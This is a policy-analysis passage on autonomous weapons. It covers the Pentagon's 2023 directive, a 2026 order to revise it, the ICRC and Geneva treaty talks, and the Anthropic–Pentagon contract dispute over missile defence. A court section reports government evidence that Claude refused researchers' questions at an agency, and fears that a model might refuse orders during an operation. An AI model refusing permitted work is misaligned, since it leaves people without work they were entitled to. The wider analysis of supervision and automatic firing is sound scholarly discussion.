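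The clause on uncrewed vehicles goes furthest beyond air defence practice. It covers supervised weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". Neither the clause nor the part of the flow chart that covers it includes the words "local defense" or "time-critical or saturation attacks".

A small motorboat approaching a warship at 10 metres per second and detected 2 km away would take 200 seconds to arrive. That is long enough for an officer to decide whether to fire, so a supervised gun that fired automatically would have trouble meeting the exemption for crewed ships. The clause on uncrewed vehicles has no such time condition. If the motorboat approached an uncrewed patrol vessel instead, the gun could be exempt from senior review even though a person would have time to decide, there would be people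 on the motorboat, and nobody would be aboard the vessel the gun protects. The law of war would still restrict the shot, and commanders could still require a person to approve it.

A vessel without a crew may need automatic defence against a fast missile more than a crewed warship does, because nobody aboard can defend it by hand and a remote operator sees the threat later than a sailor on deck would. This supports an exemption for uncrewed vessels that is limited to fast attacks, as the exemption for crewed vessels already is.

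In 2012 the Pentagon required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 text dropped this rule, but a weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it still needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The main gap is therefore in the new clause on uncrewed vehicles, which requires supervision. The text doesn't specify what the weapon must do if the supervisor loses contact.

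Some of the stricter wording addresses failures like those of 2003. Controls must now clearly indicate "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown lacked this knowledge. The requirement for clear controls and the new limit on geographic area apply to all autonomous weapons, including exempt ones.

Other new safeguards apply only to weapons that go through senior review. Before development, officials must verify that the design and the plan for its use account for "risks to non-targets". Before fielding, they must verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly to correct unintended behaviour. These checks are directly relevant to protecting friendly aircraft that match a missile's profile. But a new defence with Patriot's mission would probably be exempt from that review, so its developers would have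 to meet only the general requirements on testing and design.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text excluded the legal review from that waiver. The 2023 text drops this exclusion, but another paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous weapon. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which FAS quotes, also referred to "a human operator", while the new one refers to "an operator". The meaning is the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

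Some of the 2023 wording is softer. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires them to give "sufficient confidence" that it will. The newer standard is probably more honest, since no test programme could have guaranteed that Patriot would never show a false missile track, but it is also easier to meet.

Commanders also need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. A gun exempted as a defence against missiles, for example, needs new approval if a commander wants it to fire automatically for another purpose. This rule is hard to apply where the exemption is vague, as it is on distance and time.

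The Pentagon presented the new version of its directive as a modest revision. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) says that the directive's core "remains unchanged" and attributes the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) highlights a new working group that supports the senior reviews. To Klare, however, writing in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023), the revision seemed designed to ease such weapons into the arsenal.

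The text supports both readings. The definition of an autonomous weapon and the senior review remained, and the review became more detailed. But the exemption for defensive weapons grew, and the clause on uncrewed vehicles would remove the review requirement for weapons that the Pentagon is now buying in large numbers. Klare's reading is stronger on the narrow question of whether the limits on air defence carried over to newer weapons.

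### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue "an update", and required annual reviews after that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite, but the memorandum would allow either a few amendments or a new text.

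The memorandum gives only general instructions for the update, which should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with a wider policy of faster adoption. The memorandum does not mention the exemption for defensive weapons or the phrase "human judgment", but it requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Supervised automatic fire could meet that standard, but so could a weapon that nobody can stop during an engagement, provided its operators can change the settings afterwards. Putting Patriot launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown was corrective action of this kind, but it did not prevent the later shootdown of the F/A-18.

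Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) places the order amid a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over fully autonomous weapons. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month about the risks a rapid update posed to American troops and allies. He asked what would offset those risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. He listed protections in the existing text, including geographic limits and the ability to terminate an engagement, both of which have long been part of air defence.

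The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the date or kept a new text internal. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the policy may never be public. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 version is the best available statement of the rules.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a Pentagon plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with a first operating capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress or the defense secretary sets it up as a combatant command, its commander would have to seek approval under the 2023 text for uses outside the exemptions. The clause on uncrewed vehicles would then matter a great deal, because the command would mainly deal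 with such vehicles.

A revision could also change what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that hits them. Air defence has had such software since SAGE in the 1950s. Under a definition like this, officials would have to examine the system that recommends shots even when a person approves each one, as in the Tornado shootdown.

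### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law protecting war's victims, wants a treaty instead of national policies that a government can rewrite in 90 days. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed restrictions on targets, duration, area, situation and supervision, and each has some equivalent in air defence.

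| Proposed restriction | Closest equivalent in air defence | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Targets: for example, only objects that are military by nature | Missiles, rockets and shells | The computer recognises them by motion, which some aircraft share |
| Duration | Switching on automatic mode for an attack | Patriot's 2002 guidance made it the default |
| Area and scale | Engagement zones, range limits, marked towns | Ships carry their zones with them |
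| Situation: for example, only where no civilians are present | Firing over the sea or in cleared airspace | Iron Dome defends towns, and airliners cross war zones |
| Supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Hold-fire controls, vetoes, aborts | Seconds to act, and often little independent information |

Air defence matches the proposals best on targets and area. The ICRC's standard on targets is also usefully stricter than the American one. An airliner is not military by nature, so a weapon that could not tell airliners from bombers would fail the ICRC's standard.

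The practice is weakest on duration. By a rough calculation, a time limit might have exposed far fewer friendly aircraft to automatic fire in 2003. There were some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, or about 57 an hour. If crews had allowed automatic fire for only half an hour around each of the nine missile engagements, the mode would have been on for four and a half hours, during which about 260 flights took place. But this assumes that crews switched the mode on only for real missiles. A false track led to the F/A-18 shootdown, so a time limit tied to warnings would still have left aircraft at risk when a warning was false. A time limit also would not have helped the Tornado if, as the evidence suggests, a person approved that shot.

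The limit on situations is harder to reconcile with existing systems. Taken literally, a rule that no civilians may be present would forbid using Iron Dome automatically to defend a city, even though the system's purpose is to protect civilians. The ICRC gives the absence of civilians as an example, so a different test is possible, such as whether firing puts more civilians at risk than holding fire. That test would have to include the harm from falling debris.

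The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is also unclear in some cases. Patriot's engineers could have explained every rule in its software in 2003, yet the system showed false missile tracks. The ban would not cover Patriot if "unpredictable" refers to the software, but if it refers to what the weapon will do in a particular battle, the ban might have covered Patriot in the crowded war of 2003 and might not cover it in a conflict with a single battery.

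### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol.

The working definition in these talks is close to the American one. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), lethal autonomous weapons can select and engage targets "without human intervention in those functions". The person who activates one may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode largely fits that description. Its crew does not know which missile it will hit or when, but does know that the engagement will be close to the ship.

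Existing defences would therefore have to be either excluded from the definition or allowed with restrictions. Allowing them with restrictions fits better with the approaches of the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots. Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and regulate others. Neither group aims its bans at guns that fire on missiles. Excluding defensive systems by name would be riskier, since a government could call a long-range weapon defensive on the basis of its orders alone. If Bode and Watts's doubts about human control are right, some air defences might fail the test of meaningful control.

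Before the review conference of November 2026, the treaty's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged states to negotiate a protocol based on those elements within one year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding text.

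The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to that. States instead gave the expert group two years to "develop" an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons international law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. The treatment of air defences depends on that distinction.

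Accounts differ slightly on who blocked the stronger mandate. RTS named the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, adds Israel and says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian, says Russia obstructed tighter limits by drawing out the talks, while the United States merely did not support binding rules.

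The United States and Israel operate the four systems described here, but missile defence is a poor explanation for their opposition to a treaty, because proposals that ban the targeting of people and regulate other weapons would leave most automatic missile defences in service. A binding treaty would constrain these governments more in other areas, such as drones that search for targets on the ground, and in their freedom to revise their own rules.

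Supporters of a treaty have a clear majority outside the consensus process. Through an October 2026 resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC cited that figure when it said the conference had missed an opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the two-year mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

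## Whether missile defence justifies autonomy in other weapons

Governments gave automatic air defence its own place in their rules because they regarded it as a special case. Some officials now treat it as the first example of a general pattern. Their argument from precedent has four steps:

1. Some threats arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.
2. Armed forces therefore accepted automatic firing against those threats, and kept it within limits.
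3. Other weapons now face the same pressure.
4. Automatic firing is therefore acceptable in those weapons too, or will come whether or not people accept it.

Showing that automatic firing in a new weapon is acceptable takes different evidence from showing that it is inevitable. Under the argument from air defence, it is acceptable only if the weapon keeps the limits that made automatic air defence tolerable. To show that it is inevitable, one need only show that the pressure to adopt it is strong enough for some government to give way.

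The claim that there is no time for human approval holds for fast sea-skimming missiles, rockets fired from a few kilometres away and large salvos. A single slower or more distant missile usually leaves enough time. The claim that automatic firing is safely limited to certain targets is weaker, because Patriot's restriction to a class of targets failed twice in one month.

### The missile question in the Anthropic dispute

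The argument's most public test came in contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which used the company's AI model Claude for work including intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses. During the talks he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a missile attack on the United States.

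Published accounts of this exchange differ. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates it to early December 2025 and describes hypersonic missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, which carries the Washington Post's reporting, dates it to January 2026 and describes an intercontinental ballistic missile. In both versions, sources on the government's side say Amodei answered that the Pentagon could contact Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and told Albergotti that every version of the contract language it had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

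SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael gave his own version on a podcast after the talks had failed. His example was a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what the target was, but an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". He also asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones by itself to protect sleeping soldiers.

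According to Michael, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm. He replied that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. His account fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic wanted the military to call the company during an attack, unless Amodei said that first and the company offered the exceptions later. By the end, both sides agreed that Anthropic would allow missile defence, but they disagreed about whether to keep a general ban with exceptions.

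Anthropic defended the ban by saying that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, while Michael said he needed a partner to work on autonomy because "someday it'll be real". The two Pentagon statements are in tension, but both can be true if Parnell was describing only current plans.

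The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats this as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That conclusion goes further than the episode supports, since a government can refuse a supplier's conditions and still follow its own rules. But the refusal removed one outside check, a few months before the White House ordered a revision of the Pentagon's internal rules.

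### What 90 seconds would leave for a person

A missile at five times the speed of sound covers about 150 km in 90 seconds. A missile fired from China at the American mainland would fly for roughly half an hour, so Michael's 90 seconds can be only part of an engagement.

One possibility is the last stretch of the flight, when a battery near the target has just detected the missile. Bertuccelli's figures for Patriot allow 20 seconds for detection and 20 for preparing the launch. If the interceptor then needs 30 seconds to fly, 20 seconds remain for a person. In that time a person could approve a shot the computer has prepared, but could not investigate an odd track or approve shots at several missiles one by one. Michael's remark about eyesight is true but not specific to hypersonic missiles, because a Patriot crew in its van does not usually see its targets either.

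His phrase "in space" better fits Golden Dome's planned orbital interceptors, which could hit a missile while its motors are still burning. An intercontinental missile's motors burn for roughly three to five minutes. Satellites must detect the launch and the interceptor must reach the missile before burnout, so 90 seconds for everything in between is plausible.

Automatic fire at this stage is riskier than Michael suggested. A rocket carrying a satellite climbs much like one carrying a warhead, and in the first minutes radar or infrared data may not show where it is going. China and Russia also launch astronauts, so the usual reassurance that missiles have nobody on board does not hold for every rocket that looks like one. Planners could exclude known spaceports and announced launches, as they exclude published flight corridors from a missile zone, but an enemy could then launch from a spaceport.

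Neither version of the scenario requires a model like Claude to fire the weapon, because Aegis and Patriot have been able to launch automatically using preset rules for decades. The scenario supports automatic firing in missile defence, which Anthropic did not oppose, but it gives little reason to let a supplier's model select targets in every other lawful setting.

### Who may write the exceptions

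The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 combines a few exemptions with a procedure for reviewing everything else, so the Pentagon did not have to foresee 20 years of uses when it wrote the policy.

Michael's objection is stronger if it concerns who controls that procedure. The government can amend its directive whenever it wants, but it needs the supplier's consent to change a contract. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." A commander under attack should not have to ask whether a vendor's contract allows a use. Anthropic answered that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the company had never tried to limit uses case by case. Lawfare, a legal publication that Albergotti also cites, argued that Congress should set such terms instead of leaving them to bargaining between a defence secretary and a company.

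The courts have considered a narrower question, whether the Pentagon could lawfully declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. It did so on 3 March 2026 under two laws, which allowed it to exclude the company's products from military contracts. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one law in August, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for the government on the other in September. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The appeals court found that concern reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, that the judges split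 two to one and that the company has challenged the ruling.

Neither decision settles whether autonomous weapons are justified, but the evidence does bear on which software belongs in a firing chain. Anthropic thought its models too unreliable to choose targets, and the Pentagon worried that a model might refuse an order, and either fault could be fatal in a 90-second engagement.

### Whether other weapons face the same deadline

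In missile defence, the enemy's attack determines how long the crew has to respond, and a crew that waits too long loses the chance to stop the missile. An attacker who sends out a drone to search for vehicles usually controls the timing.

Suppose a drone flying at 50 metres per second spots a vehicle two kilometres ahead. The drone needs 40 seconds to get there, so a person can spend 20 seconds examining the picture and approving the attack without delaying it. If two drones fly head-on at that speed and detect each other at one kilometre, they meet in 10 seconds. A small interceptor drone can therefore have almost as little time to act as a ship's gun.

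Swarms create a queue for approval even when no single attack is urgent. If 200 drones each propose a target every ten minutes, one supervisor receives 20 proposals a minute and has three seconds for each. This resembles a missile salvo, but the attacker sets the pace of a salvo, as Iran did at Al Udeid. The commander of a swarm chooses the number of drones per supervisor, and could launch only 20 drones, add supervisors or let the drones circle until someone is free.

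Jamming is a better argument than speed for autonomy in drones. A drone that loses its radio link cannot receive approval to attack, and a force whose drones abort their missions whenever the enemy jams them may lose badly. But losing the link also prevents a supervisor from stopping the drone. Air defence crews are close to their weapons and can interrupt them, so the precedent does not support a weapon that searches and attacks while cut off.

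Holding fire also costs less in most attacks than it does in missile defence. Let p be the chance that a target is genuine, L the number of deaths if a genuine target goes unharmed, and W the number of deaths if the weapon hits the wrong thing. Firing reduces the expected number of deaths when

p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + L).

| Case | L | W | Firing saves lives on average if p exceeds |
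|---|---|---|---|
| A Scud like the one that hit Dhahran, against a jet with two crew | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| An attack like the one on USS *Stark*, which killed 37, against an airliner like Iran Air 655 | 37 | 290 | 89% |
| An invented search for a missile launcher, against a bus with 20 passengers | 1 | 20 | 95% |

The last row assumes that leaving a launcher alone leads to one death on average, because the attacker may find it again before it fires. If it is about to launch at a city, L is much larger and the threshold falls sharply. The law of war also restricts attacks on grounds other than expected deaths. The calculation still shows why a defender can reasonably fire on weaker evidence than an attacker, and why even a defender should be cautious about firing near an air route.

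### The four limits applied to newer weapons

The table compares how far missile defence's limits on target, purpose, place and supervision apply to other weapons. It describes typical uses, since most of these weapons could operate under stricter orders.

| Weapon | Target | Purpose | Place | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx or Iron Dome | Missiles and rockets, which mostly move unlike anything else | Stop an attack under way | Around a ship, or rockets heading for marked areas | A crew with a veto, often only for seconds |
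| Counter-drone laser at a base | Drones, which can move like light aircraft or birds | Stop an attack, if the drone is hostile | Close to the base, perhaps near civilian air traffic | A crew with a veto, often for longer |
| Golden Dome interceptor in orbit | Rising rockets, including some that may carry satellites or people | Stop an attack, before the target is certain | Over other countries | Remote, through communication links |
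| Swarm of attack drones | Whatever the operators define, often vehicles with people inside | Usually attack | An area the operators choose | One person for many drones |
| Weapon that searches for targets | Objects that match a stored pattern | Usually attack, perhaps on something that threatens nobody at the time | A search area set before launch | Possibly none after launch |

Counter-drone weapons come closest to the precedent. Michael's laser protects people on a base, has a short effective range and responds to approaching objects. However, its targets are harder to identify, because the base's own drones and helicopters can fly at the same speed and height as an enemy drone. A laser beam that misses also continues past the target, as Phalanx shells do. A commander could restrict automatic fire to a closed block of airspace at certain hours, which would protect friendly aircraft better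 than giving a tired crew member a veto.

Golden Dome's interceptors serve the same purpose as Patriot but have almost no comparable geographic limit. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km per second, so it travels roughly 700 km in 90 seconds, and its firing zone passes over many countries in a single orbit. Debris from a rocket hit during its climb would fall along the rocket's path, perhaps on a country that has no part in the war. The rocket, its launch site and the people under the wreckage are on Earth or close to it, which weakens Michael's argument that the system is low risk because it operates in space.

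Michael mentions a "drone swarm" without making clear whether he means defending against one or using one. The two differ greatly on every limit in the table. Automatic defence against a swarm extends what Phalanx already does to a harder class of target. A swarm that hunts for enemy vehicles lacks the defensive purpose and the short range, and its targets have crews.

Weapons that search for targets are not new either. Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area chosen before launch and dives at radars that are transmitting. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, counts at least 15 armed forces with such loitering munitions and finds that many manufacturers hint that their weapons can attack without human intervention. The best-known dispute concerns the Turkish Kargu-2. A UN expert panel wrote in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had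 used it autonomously against militias in March 2020. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission, although it had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. As with Iron Dome, outsiders know more about what the weapon may be able to do than about how its users set it.

Harpy's targets are better defined than those of a weapon that identifies vehicles by camera, because few civilian objects emit the signals of an air defence radar. But a radar can be next to a hospital, and Harpy does not check what is near its target. A Harpy strike counts as a response to an incoming attack only if the radar is guiding a missile at that moment.

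### A sliding scale of human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, reject both a single strict rule for every weapon and a loose one. Their paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars critical of autonomous weapons, describes five levels of control:

- a person selects the target and starts the attack;
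- a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them;
- a program selects a target and a person must approve;
- a program selects and attacks while a person can stop it;
- a program does everything after activation, with no further human part.

The default should be one of the top two levels of human control on the list. States could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules that depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Human supervision with a veto might be acceptable for systems that defend sites or vehicles with people in them. The paper gives Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German gun system MANTIS as examples. Human approval of each target might suffice for fixed military objectives that planners have already mapped. Loitering, swarming and learned decisions would always be reasons for stricter control, and full autonomy would be prohibited.

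This replies to the claim that exceptions cannot work. It allows new exceptions, but requires a government to state which feature of the weapon justifies each one. Under these rules, Michael's base laser could qualify, but a swarm of attack drones would not. An automatic gun on an uncrewed patrol boat would fall outside the exception for crewed vehicles, although the widened American exemption now covers it.

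The Patriot batteries used in 2003 show a weakness in the scheme. They protected people, so they would probably have qualified for lighter control, yet their crews' veto failed. Amoroso and Tamburrini do require human control to work as a fail-safe, and they want states to train users to understand the limits of automatic targeting. But the level of control should depend on how many friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby as well as on what the weapon defends, because a sky with 41,000 friendly flights and nine missile engagements calls for more checking than one full of missiles.

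### Whether air defence lowered the standard

Bode and Watts see the precedent itself as the problem. They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. In a given engagement, the system can be too fast and the task too complex for an operator to deliberate. Over decades, as armed forces handed more tasks to machines, the term "human control" also came to mean less. They argue that this practice produced an unspoken norm that a passive supervisor with seconds to act is enough. Diplomats in Geneva are then trying to define human control when their own armed forces have already accepted a weaker version of it.

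Their cases include Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. By the usual accounts, people fired at all three airliners. The airliner cases therefore support the claim that a human decision can be empty, but they provide little evidence about automatic firing.

Bode extends the argument to loitering munitions and to software that recommends targets. She writes that people still take part in all three kinds of system, often by authorising attacks, but that the demands on them reduce the quality of their control.

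It is hard to prove that a norm exists when nobody states it. Some evidence fits the thesis. Michael used missile defence to argue for wider terms, and the 2023 directive extended an exemption modelled on air defence to cover uncrewed vehicles. Other evidence counts against it. The Pentagon declined to field LOCAAS although it had been using Phalanx for years, and the Army became more cautious about automatic fire after 2003.

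An episode from 2021 also casts doubt on the thesis. Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong. If he believed the rule was stricter than it was, then four decades of automatic air defence had not led everyone to accept a passive supervisor, though one officer's mistake cannot show how common that belief was.

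Bode and Watts want a treaty to make human control a legal obligation. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022), a philosopher who works on military ethics, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same weakness. She argues that a human check can make a system worse, or can exist only in appearance. In her view, a captain who picks different Aegis rules for different threats already exercises judgement, without approving every shot. If a ship's defences work better without human intervention, she sees no safety reason to require it.

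Her argument about testing applies to almost any weapon with an operator. Developers test the machine and its operators together. When operators wrongly overrule the machine, developers change the display or the training until the results improve, which tends to mean until the operators agree with the machine. In an invented example, a system judges 1,000 objects in testing and gets 20 wrong, then judges 1,000 in an unfamiliar war and gets 200 wrong. Sceptical operators catch 40 percent of its mistakes and wrongly overrule 3 percent of its correct answers. Compliant operators catch 10 percent and wrongly overrule 0.1 percent. The compliant operators end up with fewer errors in testing, about 19 against 41, but more in the war, about 181 against 144.

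| Who checks | Mistakes left in testing | Mistakes left in the unfamiliar war |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 200 |
| Sceptical operators | 41 | 144 |
| Compliant operators | 19 | 181 |

Compliant operators do better in the test, where sceptical ones look worse than having no human check at all, but the sceptics do best in the unfamiliar war. Patriot went through a similar change. Its designers had heavy Cold War raids in mind, but in 2003 it operated in a crowded sky. Davidovic is right that performance should decide whether a human check helps, but the result depends heavily on how closely the test resembles the war.

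She also doubts that choosing one target differs morally from drawing a box in which a machine attacks everything that fits a description, provided the information is equally good. That condition is hard to meet because the person who draws the box describes objects he has not yet seen, and a bus may drive into the box an hour later. Air defence reduces this problem by using small zones for short periods, while a search lasting hours over many square kilometres makes it worse.

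### Preset rules and learned models

Automatic air defences have mostly used explicit written rules. The invented Aegis rule applies only up to a height of 100 metres, so anyone can work out beforehand that an aircraft measured at 600 metres will never trigger it. This holds for every aircraft at that height, including types nobody tested, as long as the radar measures correctly.

A learned model offers no such guarantee. Engineers train it on many labelled examples, adjusting a large set of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The boundary between "missile" and "aircraft" then depends on those numbers rather than on a rule that someone wrote. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to tests in which researchers looked for weaknesses in such systems and found strange, potentially catastrophic errors that a person would easily have avoided.

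Without a written boundary, developers must count a model's errors in trials. If it makes none in n independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. At a rate of one wrongful engagement per 450,000 friendly flights, mistakes would have made up 1 percent of Patriot's engagements in 2003. To show that a model's rate is lower than that, developers would need about 1.35 million trials without an error. The trials would also have to resemble the coming war, and each significant update to the model would put the result in doubt again.

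Preset rules are less predictable in use than on paper, as Patriot's false missile tracks showed in 2003. A learned model might have done better, since it could use details of a radar echo that are not covered by limits on speed and height.

One way to combine a preset rule with a learned model is to let the model only withhold fire. The system would shoot only if a track meets the rule and the model also classifies it as a missile. Suppose the rule wrongly accepts one friendly flight in 1,000. If the model catches nine in ten of those errors, the error rate falls to one in 10,000. If the model also wrongly rejects 2 percent of real missiles, more missiles would get through, so the crew would need a way to override it during a heavy raid. But no error in the model could make the system fire at something outside the preset limits. In a swarm that uses a learned model to find its targets, by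 contrast, a model error can start an attack.

American monitoring of such models is uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* says that six had identified risks in operational use and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. The ten included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. Still, an operator who does not know how a model's behaviour has changed since testing is in a worse position than a Phalanx crew that can read the system's speed limits.

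### Why the limits lasted

The literature on air defence describes the limits in far more detail than it explains why they survived, so any explanation has to come from the pattern of events.

Perhaps these limits lasted because they were useful to the forces that obeyed them and restricted them little. Keeping Phalanx to fast objects near the ship gives up little, since the gun cannot hit much else. Safe corridors and range limits protect the user's own pilots. If so, commanders should react most strongly when automatic firing kills their own side, and their reactions to two incidents fit this explanation. After Iran Air 655, in which 290 foreign civilians died, the Navy turned to research and training. After Patriot missiles killed British and American airmen, commanders restricted firing within days. The comparison is imperfect because a person fired at the airliner, so there was no automatic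 mode to restrict.

Alternatively, the limits may have lasted because the threat was never severe enough to make commanders drop them. Patriot's critics were able to restrict it in 2003 partly because Iraq fired few missiles. If Iraq had fired thirty missiles a night during the ban on firing without Air Force authorisation, commanders would probably have lifted the ban or approved fire at ballistic missiles in advance. Iran's salvos of 2025 and 2026 could test this explanation, but public sources do not establish which modes the American, Israeli and Gulf crews used. If the crews relied on automatic fire at ballistic missiles but still required approval to fire at aircraft, a severe threat did not remove the limit on target class.

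The limits on automatic firing may also reflect the technology available. Radars of the 1980s could recognise a fast object in an empty sky but not a tank in a village, so automatic firing worked only against a narrow class of targets. Harpy fits this explanation because it attacks radars, which it can find by their emissions. If the limits mainly reflected what sensors could do, they will loosen as sensors improve, even where there is no urgent need to fire.

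The reasons for these limits help predict which weapons will keep them. Concern for one's own forces will protect friendly pilots near a counter-drone laser, but it gives much weaker protection to civilians in a distant area that a swarm is searching, because no friendly soldiers are there. There, the limits would depend on law, politics and the conscience of commanders.

### The pull-back after 2003 and the pressure since 2025

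The Army's retreat from automatic firing is the best evidence against the claim that autonomy only grows. But that retreat followed known deaths and concerned one system. The pressure for autonomy since 2025 is broader, and much of it comes from doctrine, budgets and new organisations. The weapons concerned do not yet have a comparable record.

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 goes beyond the sentence about "completely autonomous systems". According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it describes current practice, in which a human initiates actions, and future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This applies the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop to how American forces choose targets in general, so supervised automatic fire would no longer be an exception for ships and bases.

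Elsewhere, the same document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war, and adds material on reducing harm to civilians. It says that complete reliance on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but does not supply the ethical guidelines it calls for. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx does both under the department's own definition, so the statement makes sense only if it excludes older automatic systems.

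Counter-drone policy is moving faster because the threat is already present. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November that tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo covers approvals for buying and fielding equipment, not automatic firing, and components must still complete legal reviews. But, as reported, it requires no matching record of the risk of shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft. After 2003, the deaths of airmen provided the record of that risk.

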